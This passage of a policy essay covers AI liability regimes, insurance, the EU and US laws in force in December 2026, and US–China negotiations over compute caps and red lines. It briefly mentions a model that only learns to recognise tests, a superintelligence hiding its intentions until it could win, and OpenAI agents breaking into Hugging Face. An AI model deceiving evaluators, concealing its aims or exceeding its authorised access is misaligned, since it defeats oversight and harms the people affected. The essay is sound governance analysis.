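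Companies might also train their models out of small, embarrassing failures without making large ones less likely. Weil would therefore award these damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. Courts would find that hard to establish, since even developers often can't tell whether training has made a model honest or only taught it to recognise a test.

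### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also have legislatures require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer couldn't release a system unless an insurer would cover it at a price the developer could afford, or its investors put up the money instead. The requirement would work much like a licence, granted by an insurer instead of a regulator. It would restrain even a company whose leaders believed their system was safe, because they would have to convince an insurer or investors who would lose money if they were wrong.

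Insurance doesn't solve the problem of firms that cannot pay, because an insurer's money is limited too. An insurer that covered the first $100 billion in the example would charge at least $1 billion, which is the loss the company already expected. The company would pay that amount in advance, but nothing for the other $4 billion of expected harm. Insurers would also need good estimates of what a model can do, which even the best testers struggle to provide.

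### Harm that no court can reach

Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they still have to prove that the AI system caused the harm. Suppose a terrorist releases a virus after consulting three chatbots, several textbooks and a friend with a biology degree. The victims' lawyers would have to show that one of the chatbots made a difference. The Future of Life Institute's bill would help them by making every frontier developer in the "chain of development" liable, including those that trained the original model, improved it or released its parameters. A company that released the parameters would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes.

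Some causes of harm are too indirect even for strict liability. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that injures people. Meta would have made the injuries more likely, but no court would hold it responsible.

Governments are harder to sue than companies. In a 1972 case about damage from a military aircraft's sonic boom, the US Supreme Court held that the law allowing people to sue the federal government doesn't permit strict liability claims. If the government took over the leading AI projects, Aguirre's regime wouldn't apply to them unless Congress changed that law. Even then, Weil points out, officials respond more to politics than to damages. An American court could award damages against a foreign company, but the plaintiffs might not be able to collect them. Weil suggests that countries could agree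 by treaty to enforce one another's judgments, but he doubts that the United States and China would.

If a superintelligence killed everyone, no one would be left to sue or to hear the case. Liability could deter someone from building such a system only if smaller disasters led to lawsuits first, and a system that hid its intentions until it could win might not cause any. If such disasters turn out to be unlikely, Weil would consider requiring government approval before release, as for new drugs. Aguirre relies on his compute caps to prevent superintelligence.

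### The law in December 2026

No major jurisdiction appears to have adopted anything like Aguirre's regime. The EU has come closest to a general rule with its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product, so developers can be liable for a defect even if they weren't careless. Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

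The directive is still much narrower than Aguirre's proposal. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. A developer can also usually escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence is tempting for developers of models that no one fully understands. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence easier to prove in AI cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

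American courts haven't settled whether an AI model is a product, according to Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). A bill from Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would let people sue over careless design, inadequate warnings or a product that was dangerous when sold, according to PolicyRisk's *S2937*. The bill would limit strict liability if the company using the system had made a major unauthorised change. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

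State legislators have proposed very different rules. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers liable to people harmed by an AI system that someone else was using, unless the system had met the standard of care for a human doing the same task, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly. In Illinois, OpenAI supported a bill that would shield developers from some lawsuits over harm on the scale of 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, if they hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports (Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026)). The Future of Life Institute's bill would impose strict liability for disasters of about that size.

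California considered a safe harbour and dropped it. The first version of SB 813 offered "civil immunity" to developers whose models a private body had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Under a later draft, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The version that the governor signed in September 2026 contains neither provision. It sets up a voluntary system for approving independent auditors, and a completed audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A developer can therefore use a good audit as evidence of care in a negligence case, but the audit would be no defence under strict liability.

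## What the United States and China could agree on

Laws and lawsuits in one country wouldn't stop companies in the other from building a superintelligence. A cap or a ban therefore has to be one that both governments would sign and still obey five years later, when one of them might gain by cheating.

### The talks so far

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on it, and the meeting produced no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

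Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new AI dialogue at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The first session took place in September, alongside trade talks in New York and Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

On 25 September the White House announced the dialogue and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. China published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they differ slightly. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised another exchange "by November", while Beijing called them the "AI Dialogue" and promised it "in November". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so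 a treaty that banned "super intelligence" in his sense would ban ordinary chatbots too.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account doesn't mention military operations.

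The governments set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. By early December, neither government appeared to have published any result. Trump and Xi plan to meet again on 14 and 15 December at the G20 summit near Miami, and AI regulation is among the reported topics, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article for German investors.

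The agenda so far includes no limit on AI development. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier suggested discussing what to do about AI agents that no one can control and cyber and biological weapons reaching terrorists and other non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

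The incident channel is the most practical result, but it would have done little good in July. If OpenAI's agents had broken into Alibaba instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have suspected an American cyberattack, and a quick explanation from Washington could have calmed things down. But OpenAI took a week to trace the real attack to its own agents, and state law wouldn't have required it to report what it found, so Washington might have had no explanation to send. To be useful, the channel needs laws in both countries that make companies report incidents quickly.

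A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### What the two presidents say they want

Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would oppose "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. His position leaves room for an agreement about particular dangers, but little room for a cap on training.

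Xi talks more about access to AI than about limits on it. In Shanghai in July he said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he encouraged other governments to use open-source AI. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Neither the Chinese nor the US government appears to have proposed a compute cap or a ban on superintelligence.

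China's support for open models would complicate either rule. Its leading laboratories publish the parameters of many of their best models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private. A ban on models that can carry out serious cyberattacks would at some point force Chinese laboratories to stop publishing their best models. They would lose customers, and Beijing would lose some influence abroad. American companies could more easily keep selling access to a similar model with safeguards, if the rule allowed that.

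### An equal ceiling

A compute cap looks fair because the same number applies to everyone, but its effect depends on who has more chips.

Suppose an American company has a million chips as fast as H100s and a Chinese company has 100,000. At full speed, the American company would reach Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP in about 12 days and the Chinese company in about four months. The cap would limit both companies to training runs of the same size. Without it, the American company could use those four months for a run of 10^28 FLOP, ten times larger than its rival's.

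The American company would still have its model months earlier, and it could run ten times as many experiments and serve ten times as many customers. But the cap would take away the advantage it is spending the most to get, and the remaining competition would be over methods and data, where extra chips help less. An American president who believed that the country was winning because of its chips would struggle to win support for this at home. A treaty also needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.

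If the ceiling is high enough, it binds only the United States at first. A laboratory that started from DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, and quadrupled its training compute every year would need

ln(10^27 ÷ 3 × 10^24) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 4.2 years

to reach Aguirre's cap, which would be early in 2029. At the same rate, a laboratory that started from Grok 4 would have got there about three years sooner. DeepSeek isn't the richest Chinese developer, so the real gap is probably shorter. Still, Beijing could sign that cap at little immediate cost, and American critics would be right to point this out.

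MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would bind both countries at once, but it would preserve the lead of whichever country was ahead at signing, because people could keep running existing models. China would have to accept that its companies could never train a model to match Astra or Mythos, while Americans went on using both. Each country would also want to finish its largest training run before the treaty took effect.

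None of this would matter if both governments believed that no one could control a superintelligence, but they don't seem to. Bessent said in November that American laboratories must keep their lead because that lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

### Five, five and three

Governments have limited an expensive, countable technology before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy capped the total tonnage of their battleships and other capital ships. Britain and the United States each got 525,000 tons and Japan got 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. The governments argued over these proportions for as long as the treaty lasted.

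Japan's navy had wanted 70% of the American figure and got 60%. The government accepted this partly because the Americans and British promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, which would make it harder for them to fight near Japan. The Americans also wanted to count the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished and scrap it. Japan insisted on keeping it, and the others kept or built extra ships in return. A nearly finished training run would cause the same kind of argument.

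The treaty succeeded in holding down battleship building for about 14 years. But it limited only the size of each cruiser, not the number, and the rivals put their money into cruisers instead. A conference in 1927 failed because Britain and the United States couldn't agree on cruisers. In 1930 Japan got closer to 70% of American tonnage for some types of ship, but many of its officers were still furious. At the end of 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and it walked out of the next conference when the others refused its demand for equality.

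A cap on each training run avoids this problem, since it doesn't give either country a share. A limit on the number of chips, or a halt to making chips that can train frontier models, would bring it back. Suppose the two governments agreed to keep ten million chips between them. Each could propose a principle that sounds reasonable:

| Basis for dividing ten million chips | United States | China |
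|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5 million | 5 million |
| Present holdings, if the United States has ten times as many | 9.1 million | 0.9 million |
| Size of the economy | About 6 million | About 4 million |
| Population | About 2 million | About 8 million |

No inspector can settle which row is right. As with the cruisers, a treaty that limited training would lead companies to put more effort into what it left open, such as reasoning at run time, better data and better algorithms. Whichever country did better at these would defend the treaty, and the other would call it a trap.

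### Chips as the price

To Beijing, American export controls already look like a compute cap that applies only to China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened them to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

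Beijing would gain little from signing a mutual compute cap if US export controls on chips stayed in place. The obvious bargain is for the United States to sell better chips to Chinese data centres that let inspectors visit and check their location, and for both countries to accept the same limit on training compute.

This bargain is hard to strike. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip Chinese companies may buy under licence, and Bessent says they have ordered few while they try to build their own. He thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind". If so, American chips are valuable to China, but the United States has less reason to sell them. The offer will lose value as Chinese factories improve. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus in China that more American restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

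Monitoring is also a sensitive subject. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed tracking devices for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had similar security risks. MIRI's draft would go much further by putting foreign inspectors in the factories that China is building to avoid depending on other countries.

Even a simple register of chips would be hard for China to fill in truthfully, because it would have to list smuggled chips, and the US Commerce Department could use it to find and punish the smugglers. A rational Chinese official would leave those chips out, and American intelligence agencies that noticed would accuse China of cheating on the first day. To prevent this, the treaty would need an amnesty for chips already in China, which would be politically difficult in Washington.

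According to one analysis, the two governments' trade teams now run the AI talks, which are likely to move towards export controls and the governance of models (Fudan University). This means the same negotiators can offer chips in exchange for inspections, but also that tariff disputes could disrupt the AI talks. Parts of the trade truce expire on 10 January 2027, and China has announced its own export controls on some robots, starting on 29 December.

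### Rules that favour no one openly

Red lines avoid most of these arguments. Under a rule such as "No AI may launch a nuclear weapon," the two countries don't have to agree on a ratio between their compute limits, and neither has to admit that it is behind.

Such rules also have supporters in both countries. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, were among the Chinese scientists behind the Beijing red lines of 2024. They are well connected but can't commit their government, whereas the Biden–Xi statement came from the government itself. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, notes that the military understanding of November 2026 is broader because it also covers conventional operations.

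That broader understanding shows how loosely governments can read a red line. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision, then spoke only of "major" operations. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Either government could break the rule under one reading and honestly claim to have kept it under another. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

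Vague wording also makes agreements easier for governments to sign. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit, which both used the phrase "strategic stability", and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity" (*China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, 2026). That is fine in a communiqué, where each side can tell its own public what it wants to hear. In a ban on AI improving AI, the same ambiguity would let companies in both countries say that their engineers direct the work while they automated it as fast as they could.

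A rule is easiest to keep when it forbids something neither side wants to do:

| Rule | Cost to the United States | Cost to China | Could a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI control over nuclear weapons | Almost none | Almost none | Hardly at all |
| No models that help terrorists make biological weapons | Some delays and lost features | Also the free publication of some models | Partly, by testing released models |
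| No AI improving AI | The main research plans of OpenAI and Anthropic | Similar plans at its own laboratories | Only by reading research records |
| Equal training cap of 10^27 FLOP | Its advantage in the largest runs | Little at first | By watching large data centres |
| Equal training cap of 10^24 FLOP | All new frontier models | Its chance to catch up | Only with inspectors at many small sites |

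The rule on nuclear weapons is the easiest to sign but would do the least to prevent superintelligence. The rule against AI improving AI would do much more, but the best laboratories in both countries would have strong reasons to cheat.

The rule on biological weapons looks like the best candidate for a new agreement. Both governments fear terrorists, and Bessent has already mentioned the subject. Each country could also partly check the other's compliance, because American testers can download and test published Chinese models, and Chinese testers can try the American products on sale. Neither could test a model that the other kept inside a laboratory. When scientists disagreed about whether a model had given a terrorist meaningful help, each government would probably side with its own companies.

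### How a ban would fare inside China

Even if a government signs an agreement in good faith, its officials may not enforce it. One critic compared ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* with how Chinese politics works and concluded that the plan relies on conditions China doesn't meet.

ControlAI's plan depends on regulators that are independent of politicians. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and often enforce rules in bursts when the leadership asks for them. In 2020, they halted a record share offering by the payments company Ant Group days before it was due to list. They had plenty of power, but they acted after Ant's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulation in a speech. A regulator like that could shut a laboratory overnight, but it could also be told to overlook one. The critic mainly fears the second possibility, in a scenario that begins with one underreported training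 run and ends with a laboratory close to superintelligence and a regulator that is either unaware or complicit.

Chinese local officials can also obstruct enforcement. Their careers have depended heavily on economic growth, and an AI company brings investment and prestige. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by underreporting emissions and switching off monitors, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Anhui has a similar reason to protect iFlytek, a local AI company, and Guizhou has one to protect its data centres.

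The laboratories themselves might evade the rules. The critic imagines a company that trains several models below the licensing threshold, some on grey-market chips, and then merges them. Internal review boards approve the paperwork, and the regulator, who sees nothing else, misses the jump in ability. Chinese technology companies face fierce competition and often have weak internal oversight. In 2023, security researchers found that the shopping app Pinduoduo exploited weaknesses in Android phones to spy on users and rival apps.

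The last problem is that China's interests could change after it signed. The threat of losing foreign chips gives China a reason to comply while it needs them, but it won't once China can make its own.

The critic's remedies are mostly practical. A treaty should require regulators to be competent rather than independent, and let outsiders check their work, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where Party-led agencies work alongside IAEA inspectors. International staff could give local officials equipment and training, which would also let the staff see what was happening without anyone having to express distrust of the province. Inspectors could copy a model's parameters at intervals during training and check them against the declared run. Party committees already exist inside companies and could enforce the rules if the leadership wanted them to. Members should get benefits for staying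 in the treaty, such as market access, monitored advanced chips, senior posts in joint safety projects, or a share in the profits of safe AGI.

These remedies suit a cap better than a capability ban. The more a rule depends on an official's judgement, the more it matters whom the official answers to. Under a cap, inspectors count operations and can be given false figures. Under a ban, they have to decide whether a safety case is convincing, and they could be pressured over that decision without anyone outside being able to tell.

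### How it would fare in America

Most of the same objections apply to the United States, though not equally.

American regulators have more legal independence than Chinese ones, but less than they used to. In March 2025 Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress designed to be hard for presidents to control. He also put off tougher limits on chips before his trip to Shenzhen, according to American press reports cited by HeadTopics, and remarked that nobody would want to "insult China" just before arriving. A president willing to adjust export controls for a summit could also adjust a training limit to suit a company. So the critic's proposal to rely on outside inspectors instead of trusting a national regulator makes as much sense in the United States as in China.

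Local protection is weaker in the United States. Many states compete for data centres with tax breaks, and their senators would surely lobby for them, but a federal inspector doesn't depend on the governor for access as a Chinese environmental official depended on the province, so training and equipping local officials would add little.

Evasion by companies is at least as serious, because the most capable laboratories are American. Internal oversight has also failed at one of them, OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Inspecting models during training would help against evasion by companies in either country. The United States has no equivalent of the Communist Party committees in Chinese companies, although resident government inspectors at the laboratories might do a similar job.

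The United States may be the more likely of the two to abandon a treaty. It has the most to lose from a cap now, and its policy can reverse every four years. It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. The critic accepts that the United States and its leading laboratories may be the larger obstacle at present. Sanctions would be a weak threat against a country whose companies design most of the world's AI chips, and offers of chips would not attract it. Of the proposed rewards, probably only a share of the benefits and a guarantee that China is bound by the same rule would interest Washington.

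### Which step comes first

ControlAI's conditional agreement on precursors would be fairly easy to sign, because nobody would give up anything until enough countries had joined.

Whether the treaty worked would depend on how it defined "enough" ratifications. If it required only fifty, fifty small countries could bring it into force without affecting any frontier laboratory. A threshold based on share of the world's chips would be better, but if China has only the roughly 5% that Epoch AI attributed to it, countries with 90% of the chips could ratify without China. The treaty would have to name both the United States and China as countries that must ratify before it takes effect.

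A treaty that can take effect only after certain named countries ratify it gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 such countries. The United States and China, both on the list, signed the treaty but never ratified it, and it is still not in force. The treaty did strengthen a norm against nuclear tests, and both countries had stopped their announced tests by the time it opened for signature. But other countries can tell more easily whether nuclear tests have stopped than whether AI research has.

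The staged version of MIRI's draft, in which countries declare their largest data centres first, would help build trust, because satellites can already detect the largest sites and each government could check the other's first list before handing over its own next one. Its weakness is that both governments would have to take the politically difficult step, accepting a halt to frontier AI, before either could start to find out whether the other was honest.

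A third approach would start with red lines and add compute monitoring later. It fits the current talks best, because the November understanding on military AI is already a kind of red line. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, who thinks both sides may want to build trust by starting with something relatively easy, but he means farm goods, which he considers much easier than AI and chips.

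The later part might never come, as happened with inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Delay would also make monitoring harder as more countries build their own chip factories.

The early nuclear talks suggest a different order, in which countries first ban what they can detect from a distance and leave the rest for later. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and then banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. China denounced the treaty and tested its first bomb the following year.

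The equivalent for AI would begin with the largest data centres. The two governments could exchange lists of sites above, say, 100,000 H100s and notify each other of training runs above an agreed size, alongside the incident channel and a few narrow red lines. No company would have to stop anything, so Trump could sign without breaking his promise never to stifle AI. Neither country would have to reveal its smaller clusters or its smuggled chips. A compute cap and a ban on self-improvement would both need this information later.

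An agreement by the two countries to notify each other of large training runs would not prevent superintelligence. A government that learned of a dangerous run could only complain about it, and a laboratory that needed fewer chips would never appear on the list. Stronger limits might also come too late. The first limits on American and Soviet missiles came nine years after the hotline between the two governments, and in 2024 ControlAI's lower estimate for the arrival of superintelligence was three years.
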